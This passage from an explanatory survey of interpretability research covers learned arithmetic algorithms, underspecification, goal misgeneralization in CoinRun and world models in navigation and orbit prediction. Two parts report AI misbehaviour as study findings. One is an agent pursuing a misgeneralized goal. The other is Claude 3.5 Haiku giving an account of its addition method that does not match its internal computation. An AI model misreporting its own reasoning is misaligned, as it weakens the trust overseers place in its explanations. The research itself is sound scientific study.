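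The gap is easier to see in the ten-weight network. In ARC's hand-built version, neuron A is on when the second number is larger and neuron B is on when the first is larger. If one weight, *r*, is changed from 1 to 1.5, both neurons still respond to much the same things, and a short description of either would hardly need editing. But when the numbers are 1 and 1.1, A is now 0.1 and B is 0.4. Because B is higher, the network wrongly picks 1.1 as the smaller number. The error rate rises from zero to about 1 in 57. The network's answer depends on how strongly each neuron responds compared with the others, which a description of what each neuron responds to leaves out. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues recovered is encouraging because it concerns strength, but it is a result for one neuron at a time. Cammarata also acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

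Unfamiliar text poses a further problem, because researchers describe a neuron by looking at passages that activate it, and the description is only as broad as the collection those passages come from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, argues that an explanation should prove useful on new kinds of input, since unexpected behaviour there is a main reason to look inside networks at all. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that a successful explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than we could by reading the prompt alone.

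## What have learned algorithms turned out to be?

Researchers have reconstructed most of the procedure that some networks use to get from input to answer. Nearly all of these networks do arithmetic, which is convenient to study because anyone can check the answers and mathematicians already know many ways of reaching them. The methods the networks learned are mostly unlike the ones children learn at school.

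### Adding numbers by turning them into angles

In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number called the modulus and keep the remainder. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those other pairs then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

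The team worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Here *k* is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and it combines the angles of the two numbers by standard trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

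sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b*. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the score also reaches 1 when *c* and *a* + *b* differ by 113, so the network finds the remainder without dividing.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Each step round the circle is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43), or about 0.97. An angle with that cosine and sine is 102.9°, which is two steps, so the answer is 2. The scores show why a network might use more than one frequency:

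| Possible answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to put 2 in first place, but the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 can score 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals only about 1.4, while the correct one totals 5.

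To check this account, the team replaced parts of the network with the formulas. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. These results strongly support the account, because the network depends on the parts that the account includes and does slightly better without the rest.

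The account also explained the grokking. The angle procedure developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still answering from memorised pairs and doing badly on new pairs. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

### A second algorithm for the same sum

Networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. The other had constant attention, so it could only add up the information from the two numbers. Both learned to add correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the first used the procedure above, which they called Clock. They called the second network's procedure Pizza.

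Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. Neurons of the form max(0, …) are poorly suited to multiplication, but two of them can compute an absolute value, because |*z*| = max(0, *z*) + max(0, −*z*). Pizza needs only absolute values. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and doubles its angle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, so the answer is again 2. The network can do the doubling with absolute values because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*.

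The weakness of this method is that the midpoint may lie close to the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to read. Its distance from the centre is 0.90 for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 3 and 6, which have the same sum modulo 7. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall exactly on the centre, and a Pizza network with only this circle could not tell the two sums apart. The formulas for the scores differ by this one factor:

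Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the networks apart. If a network uses Pizza, the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Their measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none). It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. They also checked whether a small change to either input's representation affects the output in the same way, as it should if the network begins by averaging the two representations. The similarity was 99% for the first network and 33% for the second.

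In a further test, the networks kept only some of their circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 33% of sums right and failed completely on pairs at certain distances. With three, it got 91% right, because the network was combining several flawed copies of the method that compensated for each other's errors.

Even on a task this simple, most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were harder to read than those using Clock or Pizza. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers stored the numbers on clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The team left the others for later study.

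McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one general method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so the network uses frequencies instead. Each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network picks the number that best fits all the frequencies. The number of frequencies should then grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it did.

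In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, looking at all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, the values going into these neurons formed the same disc, which is what averaging the two inputs would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers concluded that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

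The disc is good evidence against the original account of how the Clock network works, because under that account the multiplication would already have happened by that point. But the networks' outputs still differ. When Zhong and colleagues cut both networks down to a single circle, only one network's failures depended on the distance between the inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare the general method to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Whether two implementations count as one algorithm depends on what the reader wants to predict, and the details matter for predicting which sums will go wrong.

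### Three readings of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which every step can be undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Several teams have trained small networks to compute the result of combining two shuffles, but they disagreed about what the networks had learned.

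*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to networks that combine two shuffles. It proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix of the combined shuffle. Adding angles is a special case, since a matrix can also represent a rotation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same task and argued instead that each neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a certain set, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of the shuffles outside that set.

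Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of individual neurons but that neither explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points among the same positions. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This explains why networks in the first study learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The less common kind needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

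Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by writing a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and proves an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds how far the correct answer's score leads the next best. It also calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 5 points and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. For explanations that fit well, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

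Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their explanation, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but it could guarantee nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the pairs of points were missing. They say they understand only about half of the networks. Using the explanation based on sets of shuffles, the program guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. This shows that the explanation based on sets of shuffles leaves a lot undetermined, but doesn't refute it, since the calculation may have been too cautious.

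The proofs also exposed a weakness in the more usual kind of test, in which researchers alter parts of a network and observe the effect. Stander and colleagues had used this test to support their account. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. Such tests can therefore count against a wrong explanation but may give little support to a right one. A wrong explanation is less likely to produce a proven guarantee, but proving anything about a language model would be much harder than checking a network with 120 possible answers three times as fast.

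How readable a network seems can also depend on the mathematics used to analyse it. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in that list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth entry, which is 5. With the numbers ordered this way, the study found only a few frequencies and a readable algorithm that turns multiplication into addition.

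### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Three accounts of how they add appeared between October 2024 and March 2025, and they seem hard to reconcile at first.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another to see which parts of the model affected the answer. The circuit they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the task, and most of them follow simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the model's scores for numbers in that range.

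The team called this a "bag of heuristics". Suppose a second neuron boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results between 140 and 165. Then 158 gets a boost from all three neurons, while 148 and 168 get only two. No neuron identifies the answer on its own, and the neurons don't have to act in any particular order. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. The sums that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but together these neurons gave the correct answer a slightly weaker boost.

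Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers rather than from single neurons. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. Each model represents a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the circle that repeats every 10, for instance, gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. When they replaced a model's activations with values from a fitted helix, the model added almost as well as before. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, middle layers combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers use to produce the answer.

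They concluded that the models use Clock. The evidence that models represent numbers and sums this way is strong, but it doesn't fully establish which algorithm they use. Pizza also produces the angle of the sum, although with varying strength, so finding that angle inside a model doesn't show how the model calculated it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People usually explain such a sum this way, but the explanation doesn't match the paths found inside the model.

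### Do these accounts conflict?

The three accounts are easier to combine than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 is a heuristic when you look at it alone, and part of a circle that repeats every 10 when you look at it with similar neurons. It could also do what the last-digit path in Claude does.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, with a length set by its activation, and the sum of a group's arrows points to the answer's position on that circle. For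 18 + 4, the sums for the groups that repeat every 5 and every 10 numbers both point to 2. Without the two neurons for odd and even results, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the answer.

For addition in this model, the heuristics and the trigonometry therefore seem to describe the same neurons. These neurons are better organised than the word "bag" implies, but they perform several overlapping calculations rather than the single clean one implied by "Clock". Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they think they missed some neurons that matter for larger numbers.

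Disagreement may remain about other kinds of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix explained addition and subtraction well, but integer division and multiplication by 1.5 less well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a different task, points out that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

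### What carries over to larger models

Circles and repeating patterns have turned up in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures. The generator combined them using the same trigonometric identities. Networks also often run several imperfect calculations at once, which correct one another. This makes the networks more reliable but harder to read, because removing one part may change very little.

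The specific algorithm a small network learns is a less reliable guide to what a large model does. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 with its ordinary base-10 neurons, getting 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle of 12, but it doesn't find the answer by moving round that circle, as a small network trained on addition modulo 12 might. When the researchers copied the relevant activations into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month.

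The same experiment shows that a correct procedure in one part of a model doesn't guarantee correct answers. Llama got only 82% of the month questions right, even with shifts of no more than a year, and most mistakes involved passing the end of December. On longer shifts, such as twenty months after October, it often gave the wrong month although its activations contained the correct sum of 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, tests found the correct sum 63% of the time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes the shared addition circuit as a reason to trust the model with unseen examples, as long as the circuit controls the output. That condition matters because in these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

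Size is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. But even ARC's network with 432 weights, which performs a simple task, has not been fully explained. The studies of language models used only numbers that the model processes as a single token, so they don't show what happens with numbers of ten or twenty digits.

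A model may change its method when it adds longer numbers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used a formula to predict how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. The formula worked for two of the three models in the study but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The study suggests that Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and write out each step of a prescribed procedure, its accuracy followed the formula too. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the study did not trace the model's internal steps. If the explanation is correct, a complete account of how the model adds two-digit numbers could be wrong for longer ones.

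## Why doesn't a high test score show which rule was learned?

Developers usually judge a network by its score on examples kept out of training. They pick these examples at random from the same collection as the training data, so the test inputs resemble the training inputs. A high score is good evidence that the network will do well on more inputs from that source. It doesn't show which rule the network follows, because different rules can give the same answers on all the inputs the source is likely to produce.

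Suppose two rules give different answers on a fraction *d* of familiar inputs. Their accuracies on familiar inputs then differ by at most *d*. If *d* is 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 examples will usually contain none of the inputs that separate the rules. If *d* is 0, no number of familiar examples can separate them, even if they give different answers on every novel input.

### Three rules for brackets

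Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task in which *d* is exactly 0. They trained small transformers to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer yes or no. Half of the 200,000 training strings were properly nested, like the brackets in a correct formula, and were labelled yes. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labelled no.

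Two rules fit this data perfectly. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*, and let *n* be the length of the string. The equal-count rule answers yes if the totals match:

*o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened:

*o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*

The two rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, and the team left all of these strings out of the training data. The table adds a third rule, first-symbol, which answers yes whenever the string begins with an opening bracket.

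| String | Type | Equal-count | Nesting | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | familiar | yes | yes | yes |
| `((()` | familiar | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| `)())` | familiar | no | no | no |
| `())(` | novel | yes | no | yes |
| `)(` | novel | yes | no | no |

Four brackets can form 16 strings. Two are properly nested, ten have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and four are novel strings with equal numbers but improper nesting. The training data doesn't determine the answers for those four, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules agree on all the familiar strings of this length. With 40 brackets, there are more than 130 billion novel strings, so more than 2^(130 billion) rules get a perfect score on the familiar ones.

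The networks used only a few of these possibilities. The team trained 270 of them, with one, two or three layers, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the familiar kind that were held out of training. On 1,000 novel strings, 66 networks answered yes every time, as the equal-count rule does. Another 28 came close to the nesting rule by answering no at least 90% of the time, but only three of them answered no every time, as the rule itself does. A further 18 followed the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues conclude that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. That fits the equal-count and first-symbol groups well, but many of the deeper networks gave a mixture of answers.

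On familiar strings, the first-symbol rule gets every "yes" string right but only about half of the "no" strings, so a network that relied on it would score about 75%. The 18 networks in the first-symbol group scored at least 99%. They must have used a better procedure on familiar strings, with the first bracket deciding their answer only when the string was novel.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, when it was an easy way to lower the loss, and that the networks later learned to override it on familiar strings without removing it. All 18 networks had a single layer and no weight decay, while every one-layer network with weight decay followed the equal-count rule. This pattern fits their explanation if weight decay removes parts that the network no longer needs. Most one-layer networks also seem to go through a first-symbol phase during training, although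 the team could check only five points in each run. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated the part of the network responsible.

### What tipped a network towards one rule

The rule a network learned depended heavily on its number of layers. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and only about 2% of them mostly followed the equal-count rule. Three-layer networks varied most. Of 90 such networks, 20 were close to the equal-count rule and 13 came within 10% of perfect nesting. The number of attention heads in each layer made no measurable difference.

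Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it pushed those with one or three layers towards the equal-count rule and those with two layers towards the nesting rule. If weight decay favours the simplest rule, as people often expect, then which rule is simplest must depend on the network.

Chance also had a large effect. Li and colleagues trained each design 15 times, using five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the same data. Changing only the starting weights or only the ordering often changed a network's accuracy on novel strings by ten percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme case.

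A network's rule can even change after its score on familiar strings has stopped changing. Networks that ended up with the nesting rule often reached it long after mastering the familiar strings. Two developers who stop training at different times could therefore get the same test score from networks that follow different rules.

The team found a similar split in a language task, in which 79 transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training sentences fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. The rules give different results for sentences like "My unicorn that does sing doesn't wait", which the first-auxiliary rule turns into "Does my unicorn that sing doesn't wait?" All 79 networks handled familiar sentences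 perfectly, but on new sentences like this one, some followed one rule and some the other. The study mainly aimed to predict these differences from the networks' attention, but the networks' behaviour alone shows that a perfect test score didn't reveal which rule each had learned.

### A hundred versions of BERT

Li and colleagues chose their data so that the rules would score equally well. Ordinary data can have much the same effect. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They trained 100 copies, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On MNLI's held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6%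 and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of these examples.

The team then tried the models on HANS, a diagnostic set that includes many pairs on which simple heuristics fail. One such heuristic, lexical overlap, assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. It often works, but "The nurse called the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot called the nurse". These are the models' scores on five kinds of pair for which the heuristic gives the wrong answer, with invented examples:

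| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the pilot. | The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The nurse by the pilot saw the cook. | The cook saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The nurse called the pilot who the cook knew. | The pilot knew the cook. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The nurse saw the pilot and the cook. | The pilot saw the cook. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
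| The nurse was helped by the pilot. | The nurse helped the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best models were only modestly better than chance at telling who called whom. The others followed the heuristic anywhere from some of the time to always. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work by Juneja and colleagues found the relatively successful models and the failures in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training can end in either basin.

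D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in that data, and a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. When the features are equal, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, so weights of 1 and 0 do as well as 0 and 1. On a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

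D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule fits the data better than the intended one. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. This is a shortcut, a rule based on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The ink conveyed the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower on familiar images. In an underspecified problem, a network with the intended rule would score just as well as the others, but the training procedure cannot pick it out.

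Developers can train the same model several times to get some idea of which problem they have. If every run has the same fault, the data is a likely cause, while faults that vary between runs suggest underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in medical imaging, computer vision, language processing and predictions from health records. BERT seems to have had both problems, since all 100 models failed on passive sentences but differed widely on the rest.

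### The coin at the end of the level

When a network controls an agent, the rule it has learned can look like a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and only the coin gave reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" worked equally well on every training level.

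When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it pursues the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

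Even a test with moved coins can mislead, because an agent may hit the coin by accident on its way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues likewise compared their agents with one that couldn't see the coin.

A little variety in training can make a large difference. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and that agent kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

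Moving the coin ruled out one rule but left others. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Further experiments favoured "go right". In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. The training mazes fit both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the developers wanted.

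### Directions without a map

A network may also seem to have learned the layout of a city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly altered shortest routes and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a turn that the streets allowed. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

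Then the researchers added detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. This is how often the resulting journeys were valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
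| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk network was much more robust, perhaps because its training data included so many unusual routes. It also trained on more than thirty times as many journeys as the first network, so variety may not be the only reason.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate why legal next moves are weak evidence of which rule a model learned. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

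The researchers therefore designed a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same onward journeys after different routes to the same intersection. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map. They also applied a similar test to language models, using logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

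Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they altered the activations to indicate a different intersection, the network's next move was right for that intersection in 93% of 200 trials. They think the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location on it, because the intersections are represented in superposition and the signal for another intersection can override the current one when the current one is weak.

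This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination. Those conditions hold for 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the map reconstruction test. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a severe detour test, however, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

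The reply is convincing for the random-walk network but not for the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in those networks to the same standard, and detours disrupted them most easily. So failure on novel inputs, like success on familiar ones, can have more than one explanation. An illegal turn may come from an inaccurate map or from an accurate map that the network uses incorrectly.

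### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a transformer would resemble after training on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.)

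The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it a small number of correct forces to learn from. A network that already worked with Newton's law should need little help with this. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled the true law:

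True law: *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

One of the five: *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

The second formula doesn't even depend on the distance *r*. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

They also ran a small test on three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

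Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit network's trouble to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on them.

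Liu and colleagues trained transformers on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. When a network could use only two, a linear formula could calculate the force from its activations almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, a linear formula could calculate the dimensions of the ellipse just as precisely, but the force less well, with an *R*² of about 0.9. These measurements show that the networks contained this information, but not how they used it. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, perhaps a planet with two suns, but they didn't test this. On ordinary orbits, the network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it over the force-based one.

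## How are new inputs designed to expose a fault?

An ordinary test score doesn't show which rule a network follows, so people have to design inputs that do. They mostly use black-box tests, which involve only a system's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run them on commercial models too.

### Inputs on which two rules disagree

In the most direct method, the tester starts with two rules that the network might have learned, stated precisely enough to work out what answer each would give. The tester then tries inputs on which the answers differ, as researchers did with the misordered brackets and the HANS sentences. Suppose someone suspects that a spam filter blocks messages that contain the word "free", not messages that offer easy money. The "free" rule would block "Are you free on Tuesday?" and allow "Claim your cash prize now", while the "offers" rule would do the reverse. If the filter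 blocks the first message, allows the second and treats many similar messages the same way, it isn't following the "offers" rule, but it could still be following some rule other than the "free" one.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect. The tester needs to know whether that difference should change the answer, but doesn't need a theory about the network. If a program that rates the tone of reviews calls both "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor" negative, then the word "not" had too little effect, at least in this sentence. If testers give credit only when both answers are right, a program that guesses at random between two answers scores about 25% instead of 50%, and one that always gives the same answer scores zero on pairs whose correct answers differ.

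To build a contrast set, an expert makes several small edits to an existing test example, usually ones that change the right answer, to see whether the system's answer changes where it should. This takes skilled work and finds faults only near existing examples. The edits also have side effects. For instance, adding "not" makes a sentence longer, so a careful tester would add a word that leaves the right answer unchanged to another copy, to check whether the extra length alone changes the system's answer.

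### CheckList's three types of test

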